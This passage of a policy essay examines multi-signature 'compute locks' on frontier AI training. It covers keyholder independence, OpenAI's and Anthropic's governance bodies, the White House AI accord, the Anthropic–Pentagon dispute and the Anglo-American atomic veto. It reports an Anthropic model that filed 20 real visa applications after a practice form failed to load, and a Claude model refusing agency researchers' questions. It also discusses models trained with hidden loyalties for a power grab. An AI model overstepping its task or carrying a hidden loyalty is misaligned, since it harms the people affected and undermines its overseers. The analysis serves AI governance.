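A shared cause, such as a faulty update to software that all the holders use, could also freeze a scheme. In a 5-of-9 scheme, blocking a run also takes five holders, so the same arithmetic applies. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign, the risk of a freeze is 0.09% if the reasons are independent and 1.06% if a tenth of each holder's risk comes from a shared cause.

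### An audit of independence

Before relying on a signing rule, a designer should find out what the keyholders have in common. The table lists seven things to check for each keyholder.

| Check | What to ask | How one cause could capture several holders |
|---|---|---|
| Appointer | Who can choose, renew or remove the holder? | A leader replaces holders who refuse |
| Paymaster | Who pays the holder now, and who is likely to employ them next? | A funder threatens several budgets or careers |
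| Jurisdiction | Whose police and courts can reach the holder, their family or the key? | A government issues one emergency order |
| Information source | Who tells the holder what a run is for? | Several holders believe the same false report |
| Software supplier | Who makes the tools the holder uses to assess and sign requests? | An attacker alters one product, as at Bybit |
| Profession | Whom does the holder work with and trust, and what do they do out of habit? | The same approach works on several people, as probably happened at Drift |
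| Political camp | Whom does the holder want to see in power? | Several holders sign willingly |

The Ronin theft shows that the audit also has to cover who else can use each key. An auditor who checked only who ran Axie DAO's validator would have missed that someone else had permission to use its key.

One person may reach different holders in different ways, so checking each row for a shared answer isn't enough. Suppose a minister appointed three of the holders in a 5-of-9 scheme. Her ministry funds the institute that employs a fourth, and a fifth depends entirely on the ministry's assessments of training runs. No single row links her to more than three holders, but she can influence five, which is enough to start a run. The auditor should therefore apply the blocking test to each possible plotter in turn, counting every holder that person could reach by any route.

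Two holders with the same appointer are a greater worry than two who studied the same subject, because a minister who can dismiss a holder has more power over them than a former colleague does. Shared software can matter more than it seems. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* relays the company's account of a $12.6 million theft in November 2026, in which a flaw in a supplier's networking software exposed parts of the signing keys on validators' machines. Running the validators in different countries would not have removed the flaw.

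Keyholders cannot be completely independent. Anyone able to judge a large training run has probably worked with AI developers, and the developer will always be the original source of some of the facts. A designer can try to ensure that no single cause can compromise enough holders to start a run, and accept weaker ties among smaller groups. For example, some holders might use a different supplier's software, while others receive reports from auditors who inspected the run themselves.

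An audit also goes out of date quickly. At Ronin the permission stayed in place for about three months after it was no longer needed, and Drift adopted its 2-of-5 arrangement less than a week before the theft. Someone needs to repeat the audit whenever a holder, a tool or a rule changes, and outsiders can do that only if they know who the holders are. Keeping the names secret might protect holders from pressure, but it did not protect Drift's council from the thieves, and it left the public unable to judge how independent the members were.

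### Thieves deceive, but governments can also command

North Korea appears to have been behind all three thefts. The FBI attributed the Ronin theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking group backed by North Korea, and Bybit blamed the same group for its loss. Drift says the forensic firm Mandiant confirmed that an actor affiliated with North Korea was involved. But North Korea had no authority over the signers. It could not dismiss a Bybit employee or summon a member of Drift's council to court, so its hackers had to deceive people.

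A host government has more options. It can order a keyholder to sign, and the order works even if the holder understands the request. A separate signing device and a second source of information help a holder recognise a false request, but they don't help a holder who faces prison for refusing a genuine one.

Deception also tends to stop working once someone discovers it. Sky Mavis replaced its old validators two days after it found the theft, and Drift removed the compromised accounts from its multisig. A government, however, can repeat its order in public, punish those who refuse and appoint their successors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had already been captured more slowly, through appointments.

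Courts already use this kind of authority over digital assets. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, said it had obtained a worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi covering money stolen from it. The order shows that the law still applies to assets protected by cryptography and to the people who handle them. But its purpose was to recover stolen property, so it isn't evidence that a court would force a keyholder to sign.

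A keyholder can ignore an emergency decree from another country, although that country may find other ways to apply pressure. But deception can still work across borders, as it did when the people who deceived Drift's contributors met them in several countries. Placing keyholders in different jurisdictions therefore mainly protects against governments, while giving them separate tools and sources of information mainly protects against fraud.

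The thefts may also make deception seem harder to undo than it would be for compute. Drift's attackers needed only minutes, but a frontier training run takes weeks or months. If licences expire every few days, holders who discover they were deceived can refuse to sign the next one before the model is finished, though holders under a government's orders would have to sign that one too.

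## Keyholders chosen by the developer, as at OpenAI and Anthropic

The simplest way to add a second key is to let the developer choose who holds it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body legal power over the company's leaders, so that someone can put the public interest ahead of profit. Both bodies can in principle stop a chief executive, as OpenAI's tried to do in 2023, but neither holds a key to any chips.

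### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In 2023 a nonprofit board governed all of OpenAI's activities, including the business that made ChatGPT. The directors could dismiss the chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains that they owed shareholders no duty to increase profits. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this structure. On 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that he was leaving his job and the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over immediately.

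The directors said little in public except that they no longer had confidence in Altman's leadership. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board but had not known of the plan, resigned. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) notes that the head of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, publicly backed Altman. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Nearly all of OpenAI's 800 or so employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America.

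The board could not even rely on the people it had appointed to replace Altman. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati pushed for his return during her two days in charge, and that her successor, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Altman was chief executive again within five days of his dismissal. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

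The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and the dismissal took effect. But the staff could leave for Microsoft, which had the money and chips to continue their work, and that would have left the directors in control of a company with almost no employees. Many employees also held valuable shares in OpenAI, so the dismissal threatened their savings as well as the investors' money. This is another example of correlated capture, because one financial interest turned several groups against the board at once.

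A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion when they removed him, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer the board's concerns.

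Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason to be cautious about the review's verdict on his conduct. The criticism of the process has better support. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who voted for the dismissal, testified that the board had rushed the process and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

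Dismissing a popular chief executive is much more drastic than refusing one training run, and staff might have accepted a delay. The case may therefore make an internal key look weaker than it would be. But it also suggests that before keyholders refuse, they need evidence they can show to others. A lock on OpenAI's chips alone would not have solved the board's problem, because the staff could have trained the same model on Microsoft's.

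### What the OpenAI Foundation has controlled since 2025

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. At that time, the Foundation owned about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation controls the company regardless of the size of its stake, because it has a separate right to appoint all the directors and replace them at any time.

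The Foundation's safety and security committee can also halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. But a chief executive planning a power grab might keep the model inside the company. To block that, the committee would also need a say over training and internal use.

The Foundation is also less separate from the company than its legal position suggests. When the reorganisation took effect, every Foundation director except the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Altman sat on both boards, so he belonged to the body that could remove the directors who oversaw him.

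### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold some of the power that normally belongs to shareholders. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined, Anthropic said that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader and one of the original five, still chairs the Trust.

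When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the Trust held a single special share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Trust can also remove those four. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. It has to find directors who will do so, and replace them if they refuse.

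The Trust's majority also depends on keeping its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. That left three Trust directors and three others, so Amodei had the deciding vote. A trust that is slow to agree on a candidate can therefore lose control of the board without anyone changing the rules.

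Anthropic's seven co-founders hold most of the remaining power. A company they own together has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes, a 4-of-7 rule. Dario Amodei therefore cannot decide the founders' vote by himself, although his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is one of the other six.

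### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment in 2023 and included a way to undo it. Large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained power. The agreement governing the Trust is not public, according to loops, so outsiders cannot check the details.

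According to thezvi's reading of the share-listing prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees. Employees vote on special matters through their own class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Google and Amazon receive shares without general voting rights.

This makes it harder for a large investor to take control of the Trust, but the power to overrule the Trust now lies with the people it is supposed to check. Anthropic's employees and founders could defeat the Trust by voting together, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board.

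TIME reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients in November 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. He may well be right that the Trust could not remove a chief executive so abruptly. That is reassuring for investors, but it also means the Trust would act more slowly in an emergency, which is a drawback for anyone worried about what the chief executive might do.

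### Evaluators who can publish but not refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the pledge on 12 September in an essay calling for the industry to slow AI progress, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that had already taken part in a pilot review of OpenAI's safeguards.

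Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can challenge those redactions publicly as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks.

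These terms let METR warn people about a dangerous run, but they do not require Anthropic to get METR's approval before starting one. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change course, while METR depends on someone with that kind of power reading its report.

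Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. Krell still preferred the arrangement to none, and said he would judge it by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

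Evaluators could be more useful if they worked with a body that can refuse. If METR discovered that someone had trained a hidden loyalty into a model, the Trust could show directors and staff evidence from people Anthropic does not employ. OpenAI's board had nothing comparable to give Shear when he asked for its reasons.

### Why let a developer choose at all?

A developer knows who can understand its work and can give those people information it would hide from a stranger. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture even from METR, partly because METR's staff may also work for other companies. A keyholder imposed by law might receive even less information, and might have to approve runs without understanding them.

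Internal keyholders can also act quickly. OpenAI's board replaced the chief executive in a day, whereas a court or a group of states would probably take much longer. In moving so fast, the directors skipped the steps that might have won them support. But they could have prepared their case in advance and still acted on the day they chose.

The main objection is that these holders depend on the company for their positions, their information and sometimes their future careers. Anthropic's trustees, for example, serve one-year terms, so a trustee who makes trouble can lose the seat within a year without anyone having to give a reason. The other trustees make that decision, though, and Anthropic only advises them. A single long term would give each trustee more protection but make a bad one harder to replace.

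METR's position is less secure. Anthropic gave it access voluntarily, so the company can presumably end that access or decline to renew it. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic, especially now that it has public shareholders. That probably protects METR in normal times, but embarrassment would matter much less to a leader about to seize power.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic says that its evaluators should have none either. But a trustee who hoped for a job at the company would still have a reason to avoid a fight with it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left within the year to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company to get the job, but the remaining trustees have seen that an executive post can follow a term on the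 Trust.

A rule that barred trustees from working for the company for several years after their terms end would remove most of that temptation. It would also put off some of the best candidates, since few people understand frontier AI and many of them want to work in it. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a body with so few members, where one trustee's vote can decide who sits on the board.

Of the ways keyholders depend on the developer, their reliance on it for information is the hardest to fix from inside the company. Anthropic must notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business, but a training run for a disloyal model could look like routine product work. The trustees would need the right to see every large run, and they would need their own evaluators to explain it.

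### A lone executive or the whole company

Keyholders chosen by the developer could stop a chief executive who acts alone. If Amodei wanted a run for his own purposes, the Trust's directors could dismiss him, and he would need at least three other founders as well as the employees to overrule the Trust. At OpenAI, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman. Either way, someone would first have to notice the plan, and the directors would have to withstand the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's board.

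The directors might find this easier than in 2023. Employees who rebelled over an unexplained dismissal might not defend a leader whom evaluators had caught building a secretly loyal system. But a dismissed chief executive who still controlled the company's AI systems could keep working without any staff, so the directors would also need to be able to cut off his access.

These keyholders offer little protection if most of the company wants the power grab. At Anthropic, founders and employees who expected to gain from it could overrule the Trust and dismiss METR. OpenAI's Foundation has a stronger legal position, but its directors would have to resist staff and investors who had already forced out one board.

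A designer who applies the blocking test should therefore count these holders differently depending on who is plotting. A trust or foundation can count as a separate signature against a lone executive if its members have secure terms and their own source of information. But the developer and every holder it chose should count as one signature if the whole company is plotting. A head of state could also put pressure on all of them at once, because the companies, the Foundation and the Trust are all subject to American law.

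## The United States government as keyholder over private compute

The US government is the obvious candidate to hold a key that no developer controls, because it has legal authority over the developers and their overseers. A host government can require a lock by law, whereas a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Its police can enter a data centre and cut the power, and its intelligence agencies may discover that a customer is a front for a foreign army. The US government also has a mandate from voters. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

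Even a purely private scheme might need the government's help. Rival companies that held keys to each other's chips would be agreeing on how fast each could develop AI, which might break competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

But a government can use the same powers against the other keyholders. It can prosecute a company, cut an auditor's funding or appoint new judges. In the seven-holder example, the head of state got his four signatures this way.

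### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use
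- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

None of this gives anyone new power to stop a training run, so the signing rule for training is still, in effect, 1 of 1. The auditor can only report. If the board committee decided that fixing a problem meant halting training, it would be using authority the board already had. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

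Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text says only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law over time.

### Jay Clayton's task force

Trump also promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the force's other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

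The task force has to review how companies tell the government about AI incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing powers. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its recommendations are therefore due in mid-February 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

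The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Clayton later said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering making these disclosures mandatory. They would be useful to a government that might one day hold a key, although they would only cover incidents that had already happened.

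On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of December and will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January. The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping its commitments, but the accord remains voluntary.

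The Justice Department has set up its own AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases. It will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This coordination could help prosecutors deal with real crimes, but it could also help a president pressure a company that held a key and refused to sign.

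If Clayton and the three other leaders each held a key, a designer should count them as one holder, even though their signatures would look like shared control. They all work for the executive branch and report to the same president.

### A company that refused the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) is the best available evidence of what the executive might do to a keyholder who refuses its demands. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The department later wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, write that Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable for them, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it considered this a violation of fundamental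 rights.

The talks failed. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would label the company a supply-chain risk. Four days later, Hegseth formally designated it one under two laws, including the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The label let the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

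Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

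The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable and held that the Act did not require bad intent by Anthropic, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

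An army has good reason to want tools that work when it needs them, and it doesn't have to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But the sequence of events suggests that the department also wanted to punish Anthropic. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties pointed out in a court filing that Hegseth announced the result before completing the legally required review (described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, and its challenge was still open in mid-November.

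During the dispute, the Commerce Department also reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho. Whatever the reason for the controls, they show that the executive can restrict a finished model and remove the restriction within three weeks.

Anthropic survived all this. Public use of Claude surged, and the company listed on the stock market in November. A small auditor or a panel of volunteers would be much less able to survive if the government cut off its income. Anthropic's refusal also did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. A single developer's key gives little protection if the government can hire another developer to do the same job.

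The appeals court's reasoning could also create problems for a compute lock. The court counted it as a risk that Anthropic, which had trained the model, could in theory send it altered updates. A keyholder could interrupt military work more directly by letting a licence expire. The Pentagon might therefore refuse to use locked chips or demand an exemption for military computing. An exemption would address the Pentagon's worry about failures during an operation, but it would also let a president train a disloyal military AI on the exempt chips.

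### The Defense Production Act

The government might also try to force a company to cooperate. In February 2026, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its two limits. He noted that this contradicted the Pentagon's threat to label the company a supply-chain risk, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both essential to national security and a danger to it. The Pentagon applied the label instead.

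Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president order a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and complete them before other customers' work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, though presidents have rarely used that power since the Cold War. Wilfully disobeying an order can bring up to a year in prison. A president could use the Act to make a chipmaker supply the government first, or to make a data-centre owner run the government's training job ahead of everyone else's.

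It is less clear whether he could make a developer change its product. Under the rules for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms of sale, or that a Claude without them was a different product, which it did not supply. The Pentagon could have replied that the Act would be useless in an emergency if suppliers could escape it by writing restrictive terms.

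The Act can also help the government find out about large training runs. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to require developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither president needed a new law, so a key created only by executive order may not outlast the president who issued it.

A priority order gives the president something close to the power to permit a run, because he can make an unwilling owner provide the chips. If the chips were locked, he would still need the keyholders' signatures. He might claim that a company's signature is a service he can order, but that argument would be much harder to use on a legislature, and an order has little force against a keyholder abroad.

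### Europe and Illinois

The European Commission has stronger formal powers than Clayton's task force. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

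The Commission is a useful outside check because it does not answer to the American president. But the main penalty it can threaten is the loss of European sales. That threat could deter a company that wants to sell its next model, though it would do little to stop a chief executive or president who planned to use a model secretly inside the United States.

Illinois relies on inspection instead, and will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. An auditor could discover that a company has been breaking its own safety rules, but a training run that takes only months could easily finish before the audit. California and New York have also passed laws on frontier AI. Several bills in Congress would go further by creating ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.

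### Is a government key a back door?

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using chips to control AI within the United States. A chip that checks whether someone is misusing AI has to examine what it is computing. Ball argues that this would be at least a security hole that the government had forced into every frontier chip, and at worst a back door through which officials could watch all the computing done on those chips. He cites Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks, partly through access that the law required for police wiretaps. He also thinks such controls would push some AI use onto ordinary computers and encourage rival countries to build their own chips.

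The surveillance part of this objection depends on the kind of lock. Petrie's basic licence would tell officials little, while a licence for one training run is more intrusive. The security part applies to both, because someone who stole enough keys or found a flaw in the circuit might be able to run the chips without permission or shut them down.

One reply is that the law could require officials to get another body's consent before using a compute key, just as police usually need a judge's approval to listen to a phone call. This would restrain officials who obey the law, but not hackers or a president who ignored the law because he expected nobody to enforce it. A stronger version would build the requirement into the chips, which would reject any licence that both the government and the other body had not signed. The government could then not use the back door alone, but the security hole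 would remain, as would the question of who can update the chips' rules.

Ball would rather have private bodies do the checking. The government would authorise several of them, and developers could choose to join one in return for protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with AI. He argues that competing bodies would be harder for one interest group to sway than a single regulator. But if a certifier's approval counted as a signature, a developer would need only one certifier to agree. With five certifiers, that is a 1-of-5 rule, so one certifier's refusal would do little to stop the developer. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to be strong to stop developers from shopping for the most lenient certifier.

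### Which part of the state should sign?

The executive branch can act quickly and has the best intelligence. It also includes the head of state and the generals, who are among the people most likely to attempt a coup, so its signature should never be enough by itself.

A specialist regulator could judge requests more carefully, but Ball gives reasons to doubt that it would stay independent. It would depend on developers for information, and every industry that AI threatens would lobby it to refuse. It might also be short of money. Ball cites the bureau that enforces American export controls on chips, which he says has inadequate funding and outdated computer systems despite support from both parties. If the lock closes by default, a regulator in that state could freeze frontier AI by falling behind on requests. Requiring the regulator's signature would also add little protection against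 a president who can dismiss its head.

Legislators are harder for a president to command, since voters elect them separately. A legislature could not vote on every licence, especially if licences lasted only days, but it could set the rules and appoint a few people to sign licences on its behalf.

A mixture would work better than any of these alone. Suppose that three of these five holders can start a run:

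- an agency under the president
- a regulator
- a signer chosen by the majority party in the legislature
- a signer chosen by the minority party
- a judge

A president who can dismiss the regulator and whose party has the majority may control the first three signers, enough to approve a run. Requiring at least one signature from the minority's signer or the judge would stop him, and would rule out only one of the ten possible trios, the one he controls. But the minority's signer and the judge could then block every run together, when blocking previously took three refusals. A president who also controlled the judge could get around the rule, and the only remedy within this group would be to give the minority's signer a veto.

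Both parties might accept this arrangement because each expects to be in the minority at some point. It would protect against a president acting through ordinary government channels, but much less against soldiers who had already seized the capital, because they could threaten all five holders.

Creating such a keyholder would take an act of Congress, which the president could veto. Wiblin reports that after the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks this would be hard for a strong AI bill, though he sees signs that kill switches might attract enough support from both parties.

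The same obstacle would protect a lock once it became law, because a president could not repeal it alone, though he could still decline to enforce it. If the chips themselves checked the signatures, declining to enforce the law would not be enough to start a run unless he could also order the manufacturer to change the rules the chips check.

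## Allied states with a veto, from the atomic bomb to chips in the Gulf

A president can send the police to force a judge or regulator to sign, but he cannot do that to a foreign government, which has its own police. An allied state also has good reason to care who controls frontier AI in the United States, because it could be among the first to suffer if a dictator did. Britain had a veto of this kind over the atomic bomb for less than five years.

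### Britain's say over the bomb

On 19 August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, which they called "Tube Alloys". In the text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the weapon against each other. They also set a 2-of-2 rule for third parties, promising not to use it against them "without each other's consent".

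A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the joint work, share out scarce materials and settle disputes over what the agreement meant. The committee answered to the governments, so no outsider could decide whether one of them had broken its promise. Churchill also made a concession to the United States, which was bearing most of the cost, by letting the president set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war.

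Britain gave its consent with little debate. On 30 April 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need to know its views on using the bomb. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes some minor discussion between Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the chancellor of the exchequer. On 4 July, 12 days before the first test of a bomb, Wilson told the committee that his government agreed to the weapon's use against Japan. He added that Churchill might want to discuss it with President Truman when they met in Berlin. The consent takes up two sentences in the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945).

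The committee also decided that day that, for the rest of the war, the United States should get all the uranium the two countries were buying jointly. The US State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records the British members' warning that this would leave Britain with no reserve.

Britain had a legal right to refuse but no way to enforce a refusal. The bombs, aircraft and crews were all American. Truman might still have hesitated to break a promise to his closest ally in the middle of a war. We can't tell, because Churchill also wanted Japan defeated and never tested the veto. His consent also had no time limit. Voters had replaced his government by the time the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, inherited his decision.

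### How Britain gave up its veto

In November 1945, Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Officials then tried to write a replacement for the Quebec Agreement, according to a history in the US State Department's files. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped most sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the Quebec Agreement. Leading senators were furious when they learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over America's atomic bomb.

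American officials wanted to suspend almost all the wartime agreements and obtain more uranium. State Department records show that its officials did not want to make uranium a condition of aid to Europe. Britain still had reason to worry about the connection, because it was short of money and hoped for Marshall Plan aid, which needed the same senators' votes.

A modus vivendi, or informal working arrangement, ended the veto on 7 January 1948. According to a briefing paper published by the US State Department, it removed all "embarrassing political provisions", including the one on the bomb. The three governments wrote it as the minutes of a committee meeting, a form that American lawyers thought would not need the Senate's approval.

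In return, Britain got technical information in a list of agreed areas. The eighth, according to the US State Department, was the design of natural-uranium reactors. Britain was also freed from the president's control over its commercial use of atomic energy. The United States got all the uranium ore that the Belgian Congo would produce in 1948 and 1949.

This was a reasonable trade for Britain, which was building its own bomb and needed the information more than a veto it could not enforce. But the new arrangement gave Britain little help with weapons. Extensive cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. An ally that wants a lasting say over frontier AI may likewise do better if it has some capability to offer.

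### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Britain's next nuclear veto was a physical key. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States supplied Britain with 60 Thor missiles, which the Royal Air Force operated from bases in eastern England. American law required the warheads to stay in American custody, so each missile needed a British officer's key to launch it and an American officer's key to arm its warhead.

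If Truman had ignored a British refusal in 1945, he would have broken a promise, but the bomb would still have worked. An American officer who wanted to fire a Thor missile without British consent would have had to take the British key by force or tamper with the controls. That was possible, but much harder to do quickly or in secret than ignoring a refusal. The missiles were also on British soil, surrounded by British forces.

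The second key covered only the Thor missiles. Churchill and Truman had agreed in 1952 that using the American bomber bases in Britain in an emergency would be a "joint decision", but no lock enforced that agreement. Some allies may also decide that a physical veto costs too much. In 1983, Margaret Thatcher's government could have had a second key to the American cruise missiles due to arrive in Britain if it had bought the missiles, but it relied on the promise of a joint decision instead.

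An allied veto over compute could be a political promise or a lock built into the chips. Washington could promise not to start large runs without London's agreement, but a president could break that promise in an afternoon. If the chips required a British signature, he would have to defeat the lock first. British engineers would need to inspect the chips during manufacture, however, because an American designer could secretly leave a way around the British key.

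### American chips in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is the best current example of allies sharing frontier compute. The US government, on the supplier's side, has a veto, because anyone who wants to send advanced American chips to the UAE needs its permission.

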